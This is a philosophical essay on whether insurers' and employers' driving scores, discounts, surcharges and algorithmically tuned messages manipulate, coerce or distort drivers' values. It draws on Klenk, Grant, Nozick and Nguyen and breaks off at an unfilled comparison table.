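Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, you act manipulatively if you choose a method to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether the method reveals to her the reasons she has for it.

In Klenk's sense, you are careless if you don't care whether your method shows people the reasons they have to act, even if you care a lot about whether those reasons are good. A school cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level may know that pupils have good reasons to eat it. But the placement doesn't show them those reasons, and if the manager doesn't mind that, Klenk counts it as manipulative. His account also covers the politician, assuming she would have used bad arguments if they had won more votes.

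Now imagine an insurer whose software tries out three messages on similar groups of drivers, measures how much less they brake hard over the next month, and sends everyone the best one. The results below are invented:

| Message | What it tells the driver | Fall in hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| "A bigger gap gives you time to brake gently." | How to avoid hard braking | 4% |
| "Hard braking cost you $6 this week." | What it cost her | 6% |
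| "Your 12-day streak is about to end!" | Nothing about safety or money | 9% |

The software keeps the streak message. If the advice about gaps had scored 10%, the software would have kept that instead, but only because it worked. The insurer would still not care whether the message helped drivers see their reasons. So on Klenk's account the insurer acts manipulatively whichever message the software keeps, even if that message is sensible safety advice.

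That sounds odd, because the driver has nothing to complain about in the advice itself. But she has reason to worry about its source, since the software will replace the advice as soon as something else works better, whether or not the replacement is honest or useful.

Klenk applies a similar test to notifications in the meditation app Headspace, asking whether its designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate or would have used them anyway to keep people in the app. By the same test, an insurer could avoid carelessness by having staff approve only messages that give a driver an accurate reason to drive differently, and letting the software choose among those. Staff would then have excluded the streak message. This would probably reduce the effect, by 3 percentage points in the invented results.

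### Is every shop manipulative?

One objection is that the definition covers far too much, because most sellers don't care whether their methods help customers see their reasons for buying. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions count as manipulative, but replies that this isn't a problem because manipulation, as he defines it, need not be wrong.

The open-discount programme shows the drawback of this. A discount works by giving the driver a reason she can see, but the insurer may not care whether it reveals a reason, and might have used a hypnotic jingle if that had been cheaper. On a strict reading of the definition, even the open discount would then be manipulative, though harmlessly so. We can therefore use Klenk's account to examine how an insurer chose its methods, but we need something else to determine which of them are objectionable.

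The hidden-sale programme is careless as well as covert, because the carmaker wants the driver's agreement and doesn't care whether she sees the reasons for or against it. In the work-score programme, a delivery firm at least shows drivers reasons if it tells them which behaviour lowered their scores and why it matters, but not if it just removes shifts and leaves them to guess.

Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* also separates the definition of manipulation from the judgement that it is wrong. In earlier work, Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This test is awkward for driving, because a chime that sounds when you are too close to the car in front is supposed to make you react before you deliberate. Klenk's objection that we often have excellent reasons to respond without reflecting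 applies here. The chime sounds when the driver has such a reason, but the streak counter might prompt a response without one.

### When no human chose the message

In the tuned-message programme, perhaps nobody at the insurer has read the warning that a particular driver gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and interface designs and keeps whatever increases a targeted behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear who had one in such cases.

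Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two things philosophers may mean when they say that manipulation requires intention. One is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. The other is that a manipulator must have a specific intention, which for Noggle is the intention to make someone fall short of an ideal. An insurer easily meets the first requirement, since its staff set up the scoring system to change how people drive. But it may not meet the second, because its staff need not have wanted drivers to exaggerate their losses or feel unwarranted fear. On Noggle's 1996 account, then, there might be no manipulation.

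This result is uncomfortable because the same warning would be manipulative if a copywriter chose it knowing it was misleading, but not if software found it by trial and error. An insurer could then avoid the charge of manipulation by not looking at what its software sends.

One solution is to drop the requirement of intention and judge by the effects on the driver. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* considers manipulation from the perspective of the person influenced, and argues that she is manipulated only if an injustice explains her behaviour. Since technology can make injustice possible, it can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. This view explains how a driver could complain of manipulation even if no one is to blame, but we would then need to agree on what counts as an injustice to her.

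Others keep the requirement for manipulation in the full sense and say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like", a distinction that may matter little to the driver.

A more promising view requires less intent from the designer. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. A related suggestion in the encyclopedia is that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from using manipulative methods. An insurer is plainly reckless if it tells its software to reduce hard braking with any wording that works, but not if it checks the messages beforehand and misses a bad one.

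This puts responsibility on the people who could have prevented the problem, and it stops ignorance from being an excuse. It also gives the insurer a continuing duty. Suppose an employee reads the logs in March, sees that the software is sending people false warnings that they are about to lose their discounts, and leaves it running. That is close to ordinary deception, because the employee now knows the warnings are false and lets them go out anyway.

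Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. This part of the argument is much weaker now, because a language model can explain why a longer following distance makes gentle braking easier, and can reject draft messages that give no such explanation. But it will do this reliably only if someone has asked it to and checked the results. According to the encyclopedia, it is more than plausible that AI systems instructed simply to influence people will find manipulative ways of doing so.

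### Manipulating people into driving well

Suppose the tuned messages are manipulative but do prevent crashes. Susser and colleagues think even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages how people decide, whatever the result. It can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, and make them act for reasons that aren't their own. Susser and colleagues ask us to imagine a man who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds it gone overnight. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused, and suspicious about the cause.

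Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that a manipulative technology makes people less autonomous needs its own evidence. That seems right for a small matter like a streak counter, since a driver who is a little too attached to her forty-day streak may still run her life exactly as she wants.

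Susser and colleagues don't claim that manipulation is always wrong either, and allow that a large enough benefit could justify it. Scoring drivers is easier to justify in this way than most well-meant manipulation, because the benefit goes partly to people the driver might otherwise hit, who have a claim to safety whatever her preferences.

Still, many philosophers think that manipulation always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. If so, an insurer that could get the same safety without manipulation ought to do that. In Jin's experiment, a single plain text message still had an effect a month later, which suggests that honest reminders can be quite effective. An insurer could justify an exaggerated warning by the lives it saves only by showing that the warning saves more lives than a plain message like that one.

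## The view that incentives are a form of power

The political theorist Ruth Grant, in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), groups incentives with persuasion and coercion as ways in which some people get others to do what they want. She thinks even a plain discount needs justifying, though it hides nothing and misleads nobody and so is not manipulative by most tests. If we see an incentive as a form of power and not just a trade, we will ask what the stronger side is using it for, as well as whether both sides agreed to it.

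In *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), an interview for CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Grant traces the idea that incentives are a form of power to a class on the Greek play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus wants a young man to trick Philoctetes out of his bow, but the young man would rather take it in a fair fight. The class was debating whether a trick can be worse than force when a student asked why nobody offered Philoctetes an incentive. Grant concluded that people can use or abuse coercion, persuasion and incentives alike. For example, police use coercion legitimately when they enforce a just law, while a swindler abuses persuasion.

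An incentive isn't legitimate just because both sides agree to it. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, give the example of paying a customs official to overlook a smuggling operation. Both sides gain and neither forces the other, but the payment is still a bribe.

### Prices and incentives

Grant and Sugarman use the word "incentive" more narrowly than most people do. They mean an extra benefit that someone offers to get a particular response, and that is neither earned nor a natural result of the act. A bonus meant to draw out unusual effort is an incentive in this sense, but a wage isn't, because it pays for work.

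A cheaper insurance premium can be a price correction or an incentive. If an insurer cuts its flat $1,000 premium to $900 for careful customers because insuring them costs only $900, it is correcting a price. Taking off another $50 for a month without hard braking is an incentive. Real discounts probably mix the two.

Grant and Sugarman also deny that the amount of an incentive can be fair or unfair. In their view, an incentive isn't payment for anything, so the right amount is whatever gets the result efficiently. The pricing model by He and Mintz sets discounts in roughly this way. But Grant and Sugarman see a problem when researchers pay some volunteers more than others to get them to sign up, because those who get less can reasonably ask why. Two equally careful drivers with different discounts could ask the same question.

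### Purpose, consent and character

Grant judges any use of power by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and how it affects the character of the people involved.

She told the CFA Institute that plea bargaining fails the test of purpose. The prosecutor and the defendant may both be happy with the deal, but either an innocent person pleads guilty or a guilty one gets less punishment than he deserves, and courts exist to prevent both outcomes.

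Preventing crashes and lowering an insurer's costs are both legitimate purposes, so the open-discount programme passes. The tuned-message programme passes if the software is designed to make driving safer, but not if it is designed to keep drivers in the app for its own sake. A delivery firm has good reason to keep dangerous drivers off the road. But if it raises the threshold in a slow month because it has too many drivers, it is using a safety score to cut staff. The hidden-sale programme isn't an incentive, because nobody offers the driver anything. The carmaker may legitimately want to earn money, but that doesn't justify the secrecy.

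An organisation can also use its power outside the area where that power is legitimate. Grant and Sugarman describe a psychology professor who gives students extra credit for taking part in research. The professor has authority over grades because of the course, and is using it to get something unrelated. Tesla may be doing something similar by scoring miles driven by its driver-assistance system as a perfect 100, which gives an owner a reason to use a product that Tesla sells. If Tesla's defence is that the system drives more safely than the owner does, it could score those miles by how the system drove, as it does with the owner's.

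Grant worries less than many critics about whether people accept incentives voluntarily. Grant and Sugarman say that someone who gets an offer can refuse it and "remain no worse off than before". They don't think a large offer to a poor person is coercive just because it is large. Paying someone $1,000 to fill in a questionnaire would be foolish, but not unethical. By this reasoning, a poor driver who signs up for a $150 discount that a rich driver would ignore has still chosen freely.

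People who hold this view worry much more about dependence. The professor's students need their grades, and a delivery driver needs her shifts. The driver would be worse off if she refused to be scored, so the work-score programme fails their test unless she could get similar work elsewhere. The open-discount programme passes as long as drivers who refuse pay the old price. The hidden-sale programme never offers drivers a choice.

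In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant says that having a choice isn't enough, because a mouse in a maze can also choose between left and right. A driver in the tuned-message programme can ignore any message, but software that tries messages on her and keeps the ones that change her behaviour treats her much as an experimenter treats the mouse. Grant prefers persuasion where it might work, and the plain text message that Jin tested suggests that persuasion sometimes works.

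The character test is partly about what constant rewards do to people's motives, which the next section discusses, and partly about offers that get people to act against their better judgement, especially when a moral principle holds them back. Grant and Sugarman give the example of the Willowbrook State School, where researchers who wanted to infect disabled children with hepatitis offered parents a place for their child in a residential facility that was otherwise hard to get into. The parents' concern for their children was a good reason to refuse, but the researchers used that concern to get them to agree.

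Few people object on principle to driving carefully, but some object to being tracked. The substitute teacher with the State Farm discount calls tracking an invasion. If she means only that it is unpleasant, the discount makes up for that, but if she thinks companies have no business following people around, the discount has got her to act against a principle. An insurer that makes everyone the same offer can't know which customers object on principle, and Grant and Sugarman admit that this is a practical difficulty for their view. But in the tuned-message programme, the software can detect who is reluctant and what overcomes the reluctance, so the insurer no longer has that excuse.

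The work-score programme can do worse, because a driver who is one hard brake away from losing her shifts has a reason to brake late for a pedestrian. Grant and Sugarman call an incentive a bribe when it induces someone to act irresponsibly or against her duties. A badly designed threshold has nearly that effect, even if the firm does not intend it. The hidden-sale programme affects the character of the carmaker's staff more than the driver's, because the staff have to get used to misleading customers.

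Grant gives no method for combining the tests. Garvey (2011), in *Strings Attached*, a review of her book, says they seem to come from rival moral theories. The concern with purpose looks consequentialist (it judges acts by their results), the concern with consent comes from Kant, and the concern with character comes from Aristotle. He wonders whether they are compatible. The philosopher Brennan (2012), in *Some Praise for Strings Attached*, expects some readers to dislike the lack of necessary and sufficient conditions, though he thinks the book asks the right questions. Suppose tuned messages prevent crashes but also treat drivers like mice. We can use Grant's tests to describe what is good and bad about the programme, but two people who accept all three could still reach opposite verdicts.

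### Manipulation as pressure

Some philosophers place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a history of informed consent. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug. She could convince him with reasons or coerce him, but instead she makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that he should take the drug, but he agrees for the sake of the relationship. Refusing would be awkward but far from impossible, and Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation.

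Joel Feinberg similarly ranks influences from most to least forceful: compulsion, coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that a manipulator stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead appeals to whichever of her motives he thinks he can exploit. They call an influence coercive only when its incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

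Few of these philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood discuss pressure as one form of manipulation, and Faden, Beauchamp and King also count deception as manipulation. The encyclopedia therefore describes the view as the claim that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative.

On this view, the work-score programme can be manipulative even though nobody hides the threshold from the delivery driver or misleads her about it. If she could find other work with some trouble, the threat to her shifts is pressure that falls short of coercion, and so counts as manipulation. The view seems too broad, because employers openly tell people to do their jobs or lose them, and hardly anyone calls that manipulative.

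In Joel Rudinow's narrower version, pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. A loss warning timed for the evening when a particular driver usually gives in is aimed at that driver's weakness, whereas a threshold that is the same for every driver isn't aimed at anyone's.

The open discount is a difficult case for any pressure account. The encyclopedia describes pressure as imposing costs on someone for not doing as you wish. A driver who turns down a $150 discount pays $150 more than one who accepts it. We can call that difference a cost the insurer imposed or a benefit she passed up, depending on what we compare it with.

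### Discount or surcharge

Suppose one insurer charges $1,000 and takes off $150 for drivers who agree to be scored. Another charges $850 and adds $150 for drivers who refuse. The first price list sounds like an offer and the second like a threat, but under both a scored driver pays $850 and an unscored one pays $1,000.

Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" began most of the modern debate about this. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the difference between a threat and an offer depends on a baseline, the situation with which we compare the proposal. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if she doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. One possible baseline is the normally expected course of events. For a driver renewing her policy, that is presumably last year's premium, and then it doesn't matter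 what the insurer calls the $150:

| Unscored premium last year | If she accepts scoring ($850) | If she refuses ($1,000) | Compared with last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Saves $150 | No change | Offer |
| $850 | No change | Pays $150 more | Threat |
| $900 | Saves $50 | Pays $100 more | Both |

Nozick accepted that a proposal can be both a threat and an offer. In one of his cases, discussed in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a dealer tells a regular customer that he will supply the usual drugs only if the customer beats someone up. The dealer is threatening to withhold the normal supply and also offering drugs in exchange for the beating.

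The handout's objection is that prices go up all the time. If a shop raises the price of bread, customers may think it unfair, but the shop hasn't threatened them. Harry Frankfurt made the same objection, according to a companion handout also called *Coercion* (2026). He proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how the person would fare if the one making the proposal played no part. If our insurer vanished, the driver would buy from a rival, so its surcharge isn't a threat while some rival sells unscored cover for $850. The baseline works less well if every insurer adds the surcharge. Removing any one of them would leave her no better off, yet together they have made refusing cost $150.

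Nozick can also distinguish a price rise from a threat by the reason for the rise. The handout uses his example of an employer who tells workers that the business will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to scare them, but a warning if the employer would close after such a vote anyway and is informing them of that.

Surcharges can also be warnings or threats. An insurer is warning customers if it tells them that the ordinary premium is rising because careful drivers have moved to scored policies. If it then adds another $50 to penalize customers who refuse scoring, that $50 is a threat. Customers can't see an insurer's reasons, but a regulator with its claims data could estimate how much of the surcharge the insurer's costs justify. The disputed case is an insurer whose costs justify the increase but that advertises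 it to scare people into enrolling.

### What a driver has a right to

Nozick saw that what normally happens can be a bad baseline. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does what he says. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Kiener reports that Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Insurance raises a much milder version of the problem. If every insurer charges extra for refusing, the higher price will be normal in ten years, and the same $150 will count as a discount instead of a surcharge.

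Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a book on coercion, thought that no single baseline suits every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another course handout, lists his three tests: what would normally happen, what the person has a right to, and how the proposal feels to her. A surcharge probably feels worse than a missed discount of the same size. But if we went by feelings alone, an insurer could turn a threat into an offer by calling the surcharge a missed discount.

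Wertheimer looks at rights to decide whether someone's consent is valid. Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, sets out Wertheimer's two conditions for a coercive proposal. It must leave the person no reasonable choice but to accept, and accepting must leave her worse off than she has a right to be with respect to the person making it. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates the role of rights with two pharmacists. One runs a private pharmacy and charges $50 for a medicine. The other has a public job that requires giving the medicine out free, but demands a $50 kickback. Both customers need the medicine urgently and pay, but only the second seems to have a claim to get the money back.

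The surcharge is a threat in this sense only if drivers have a right to buy unscored insurance without paying extra. If they have no such right, both price lists are offers. If privacy gives them that right, the discount violates it as much as the surcharge does, because drivers who refuse scoring pay $150 more either way. Anyone who objects to the surcharge but not the discount must be judging them against what people paid before.

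A third possibility is that a driver has a right to a premium that reflects what she costs the insurer. A careful driver who costs $900 and pays $1,000 because she refuses scoring is then overcharged by $100 under both lists. But the insurer can't easily tell that she is careful without scoring her.

The size of the gap matters as well. Wertheimer gives the example of a synagogue that charges non-members so much more for tuition that joining saves money, and people can reasonably call that price structure coercive. Most drivers could afford to turn down $150. If the gap were $1,500, refusing would make little sense for nearly anyone, whatever the insurer called the difference.

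Appealing to rights is less satisfying for the work-score programme. A delivery driver with a low score may have no right to more shifts, in which case the firm passes Wertheimer's test. Garnett thinks a person can be coerced without anyone violating her rights. In one of his cases, a man will leave a woman who is deeply in love with him unless she cuts ties with her religious community. She has no right to have him stay, but she is still subject to his will, and Garnett thinks this makes her life worse even though it doesn't wrong her. The delivery driver is in much the same position, and her position gets worse as the score covers more of what she does. Garnett's cases also include fair penalties for drink-driving, so coercion of this kind can be justified.

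David Zimmerman proposes a stricter test. As Kiener describes it, an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other person from something better. A delivery firm that offered scored shifts and barred its drivers from working for competitors would meet that condition.

### The economists' reply

Economists can object that, on Grant's view, every shop that cuts a price is exercising power. A reviewer for the Cato Institute notes that Grant regrets the loss of the distinction between cooperative exchange and power, yet later classes exchange as power. Her narrow definition of an incentive leaves out wages and market prices, so her tests would not apply to a discount that only reflects a driver's lower costs. Grant concedes that the line between market forces and designed incentives is hard to draw.

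The reviewer also thinks she blames incentives for other people's wrongdoing. If students who are paid for good marks cheat, only the cheating is unethical. Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer* argues that if taking part in a medical study is reasonable without payment, no payment can make it unreasonable, however large. The same argument would apply to a discount for careful driving, which is reasonable without one.

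This is a good reply for careful driving, and Grant would mostly agree, since she also tells people to look at what the incentive is for. But drivers are also selling information about where they go, and the reply doesn't help there because people disagree about whether that is reasonable. It also doesn't help with a score that drops when drivers brake for pedestrians.

Economists can explain many of Grant's examples without mentioning power. Bribing a customs official harms people who had no say in the deal, and economists have long objected to such trades. But the idea of trade doesn't give them a baseline for judging whether an offer leaves someone worse off. They defend the open discount by saying that a driver who refuses it is no worse off. That depends on what she would otherwise have paid, and the insurer sets that price as well as the discount.

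An insurer with many rivals has little power of this sort, because a driver who dislikes its surcharge can leave. It has more if all its rivals add the same surcharge, and a delivery firm has even more if it is the only one hiring. So Grant's view matters most where competition is weak. A regulator could solve much of the problem in insurance by capping the unscored premium at what unscored customers cost to insure, plus the usual margin. Insurers could still offer discounts to drivers who agree to scoring, but they couldn't pay for them by overcharging drivers who refuse.

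## The view that scores replace what people care about

Even if a regulator capped the unscored premium in that way, and an insurer ran an open-discount programme with plain rules and honest messages, its drivers could still end up caring about the wrong thing. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two old friends who both wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that neither ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

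He calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her setting, often an institution, presents her with a simpler version of them, usually a number. That version, unchanged, then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

### From getting home safely to protecting a 95

Our driver joins for the discount, but she also wants to get home safely. That aim includes a lot she has never put into words. She doesn't want to frighten her passengers or pass too close to a cyclist, she knows she drives badly when tired, and she would rather be late than arrive with her heart pounding.

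The app scores her on hard stops and seconds of speeding, but a phone can't measure how much room she left the cyclist, so the score covers only part of what she wanted.

She sees the number after every trip and knows at once that 95 is better than 93, but she couldn't say whether she was more considerate this week than last. Nguyen thinks numbers attract us partly because they are easy to take in, and psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what they can process easily. Numbers are also easy to share. Her husband will understand a 95 immediately but might not follow an account of how she now feels about cyclists.

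A few months later, she judges her trips by the score. She drives through amber lights because a hard stop would lose her points. When a friend rings at midnight wanting a lift home, she says no because her insurer, like Progressive and Tesla, counts late trips against her. If asked, she would still say that she wants everyone to get home safely. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which people describe their values as before but use the number to decide whether they are living up to them.

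Money complicates the example, since she might refuse the lift only because she wants the $150. Nguyen distinguishes incentives from values using the US News rankings of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Schools that dropped in the rankings lost donations and student interest, so the rankings were a bad incentive that made administrators chase a high rank whatever they thought of it. Most prospective students, however, seemed to care about the rankings directly, and so had taken them on as a value.

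We can separate the money from the score in our driver's case by supposing that everyone who scores 90 or more gets the full discount. If she turns her friend down because the trip would take her from 90 to 89, she may only be protecting $150. But if it would take her from 95 to 94, she would keep the discount anyway, so she is protecting the score itself.

### Why disclosure doesn't prevent it

All of this could happen even if the driver read the whole formula, agreed to it, and hoped that the score would change her. Nguyen's definition includes people who adopt the simpler value knowingly and willingly, because he thinks the harm comes from what they adopt, not how they came to adopt it. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence would therefore have no objection, and neither would an economist who asks only whether the driver understood the deal.

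Warning people about a score's limits may not help much either. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, in which the United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although it brought no concrete reward.

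Nguyen thinks value capture is harmful because people stop adjusting their values to fit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He started looking for elegant climbs instead and doing them as delicately as he could, and he came home happy. Someone who adopts an institution's score as their own goal can't adjust it like that.

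Institutions have good reasons to keep their numbers rigid. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Hides measured what land was worth to a family, but only local people could work them out, whereas a distant official could record and add up acres. Like the official, an insurer needs a measure that works from a distance, a score that software can calculate for every customer and that means the same in every county. Our driver therefore can't ask the insurer to count the room she gives cyclists, or to overlook the night she drove her friend home.

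### Capture without a manipulator

Nguyen doesn't call value capture manipulation. He doesn't assume that institutions want to control or manipulate anyone, because a well-meaning charity needs simple numbers as much as a company does. He also doesn't think value capture is always wrong. It gives people clarity and motivation, but in exchange they give up values that fit them.

Others have used stronger words than Nguyen about his book *The Score*, published in January 2026. A reader's review, Meadow Party's *The Score* (2026), says it is about how we are "manipulated" by other people's rules, and his British publisher's page, Penguin's *The Score*, accuses institutions of weaponising scores. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says only that the simplified version "takes over".

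His own wording seems more accurate, because manipulation is something one person does to another, and a driver can become attached to a score of 95 even if nobody at the insurer wanted her to. Jongepier and Klenk warn in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that a technology may be morally problematic for reasons other than manipulation, and this looks like such a case.

But an insurer could also cause value capture deliberately. If its designers add a streak because they know drivers will protect it for its own sake, and don't care whether it helps them see any reason to drive well, Klenk would call that manipulative. In the tuned-message programme, the software could end up using the same method without anyone planning it.

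### Points, levels and streaks

Gamification is the use of points, levels, badges and streaks outside games. The cartoon car that gained and lost luxuries in the Pennsylvania trial is an example. The game designer Jane McGonigal, whom Nguyen cites, defends gamification because it can make monotonous tasks fun. There is some evidence that it motivates people, at least in schools. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) found that it raised pupils' intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) by 0.64 standard deviations and their extrinsic motivation by 0.71. Both effects are large, though the margin of error for intrinsic motivation runs from 0.24 to 1.04.

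Nguyen likes games because they give us an artificial goal and let us know exactly how well we are doing, which he thinks is a relief from the confusion of our ordinary values. But according to Publishers Weekly's *The Score*, he argues that scores which encourage creativity in games distort values in institutions. One reason may be that a game ends. A chess player usually stops caring about taking your queen once the game is over, but our driver has to drive again tomorrow, among people who never agreed to take part in a game.

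### Does payment drive out people's own motives?

Value capture doesn't require payment, but most insurance programmes offer payment, and many psychologists suspect that being paid weakens the motives people already had. If so, insurers could end up paying some drivers to drive carefully when they used to do so for free.

The best-known field study, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents often collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being ten or more minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, and in the last four weeks the average was 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average went from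 10 to 9 to 8 over the same three periods.

A common explanation is that a fine turns an obligation into a purchase, so parents stop feeling guilty. The first of several possible explanations that Gneezy and Rustichini discuss is about what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents held back in case it was something serious. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew that after the centres dropped it. Drivers could learn something similar from an insurer's scoring, since a driver who has worried vaguely about what speeding might do to her premium may relax when she finds out that a bad week costs $6.

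The Haifa result may not be typical. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, and those who read about a fine expected to be late less often. These expectations are weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did. But lateness did not rise in the same way when a French city fined parents. The city had explained that lateness was hard on the staff, it based the fine on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children as a last resort.

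The size of a reward seems to matter. In the same pair's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), students answered IQ-test questions for nothing, or for a tenth of a shekel (about 3 cents), one shekel or three shekels per correct answer. Those on a tenth of a shekel did worse than those who got nothing, and those on one or three shekels did best. The researchers also studied 180 schoolchildren collecting for charity from house to house, according to Zviran's summary of the work, *Pay Enough or Don’t Pay At All*. Paying the children reduced how much they collected, though higher pay reduced it less than lower pay did. A later field experiment with students, *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), also found that small payments reduced donations, while non-monetary rewards increased them.

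Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, gives the best recent summary of the laboratory evidence, which combines 142 randomised experiments. In the usual design, researchers reward some people for a task, stop the rewards, and then observe how much everyone does the task when free to do something else. They may also ask how interesting people found it. These are some of the average effects, in standard deviations:

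| Reward | Doing the task later by choice | Saying the task is interesting |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| For doing well | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.26 |

A discount for a high score is a reward for doing well. The −0.24 means that the average person who got such a reward was less keen on the task afterwards than about 60% of those who got none. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, an earlier summary by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, found −0.28, so the result has held up well. But rewarded people also said they found the task slightly more interesting, and praise made people keener. A driver who scores 95 gets both the money and the praise, while one who scores 60 gets neither. Lehtivuori's estimate for negative feedback, −0.52, is too uncertain to show much about how a low score affects the second driver.

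Lehtivuori also combined surveys of employees and found no clear relationship between performance pay and how much people enjoyed their work. The relationship was slightly negative where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative. Delivery drivers who lose shifts because of a score would probably see the score as controlling too.

It is unclear how far the laboratory findings apply to driving. Intrinsic motivation in these experiments means finding a task enjoyable or interesting, whereas drivers mostly keep a safe distance because they don't want to hurt themselves or anyone else. Vaccination is a closer comparison, and the evidence there is more reassuring. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* reports a large Swedish study that offered randomly chosen people money for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, then checked national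 records and surveys. The researchers could rule out even small harm to later vaccination, morals or trust.

*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports conflicting evidence from an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant American adults. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated for nothing but declined when asked to consider a payment. Thinking about payment also lowered belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points. This effect is plausible, because an offer of money can make people wonder what is wrong with what they are being paid to accept. But the Swedish study tracked what people did, and its sample was not limited to those who already had doubts.

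Charity may be different because giving up your time for nothing shows others that you are generous, and payment spoils that signal. People have always had selfish reasons to get vaccinated and drive carefully as well, so a discount probably won't destroy most drivers' wish to be safe. Only studies of driving can settle whether they stay careful after the discount ends.

These experiments don't test Nguyen's claim directly, however. A driver who keeps braking gently without a discount may care about safety or about her score of 95. Her behaviour would look the same either way until the safer choice would lower her score, for example when stopping safely at an amber light means braking hard.

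### When a number is worth caring about

Nguyen thinks a precise common target is worth its drawbacks for vaccination rates or carbon emissions, but he finds it much harder to see the benefit of everyone having the same idea of fitness. Driving seems closer to vaccination, because a driver's personal view of a safe following distance affects other people, while a preference for canoeing over counting steps does not. Traffic law also already sets one speed limit for everyone. Nguyen's argument that people should tailor their values to their own lives is therefore weaker against a driving score than against a Fitbit.

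This reply depends on the score measuring the right things. If a driving score leaves out something important, all the drivers who pursue it will neglect that thing, and cyclists will be less safe. *EngThrive* (2026), a framework for measuring software engineers' productivity, suggests choosing measures for which "gaming is the improvement", and counting one as improved only if the others don't get worse. Time spent handling a phone comes fairly close to being such a measure, because a driver can hardly reduce it without paying more attention to the road. Hard braking doesn't, because she can reduce it by driving through amber lights.

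People can also adopt a score to control themselves. A driver who can't leave her phone alone may want a score as a constant reminder. Nguyen doesn't count this as value capture if she treats the score as a stand-in for what she cares about and regularly checks whether it is helping. She might ask every few months whether she feels calmer and her passengers are more at ease, and delete the app if not.

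He suspects that people often lose this control without noticing. Many have told him that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he himself absorbed the philosophy profession's journal and department rankings without anyone telling him to care about them, and became so bored with his work that he nearly quit. Asked in the book how to stop playing other people's games, he answers, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

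An insurer that scores driving could show "good" instead of a number to everyone who has earned the full discount, so they would have no high number to protect. Some drivers would probably enjoy the app less, and some might drive a little less carefully.

### What each view implies for the four programmes

| View | Open discount | Hidden sale | Tuned messages | Work score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
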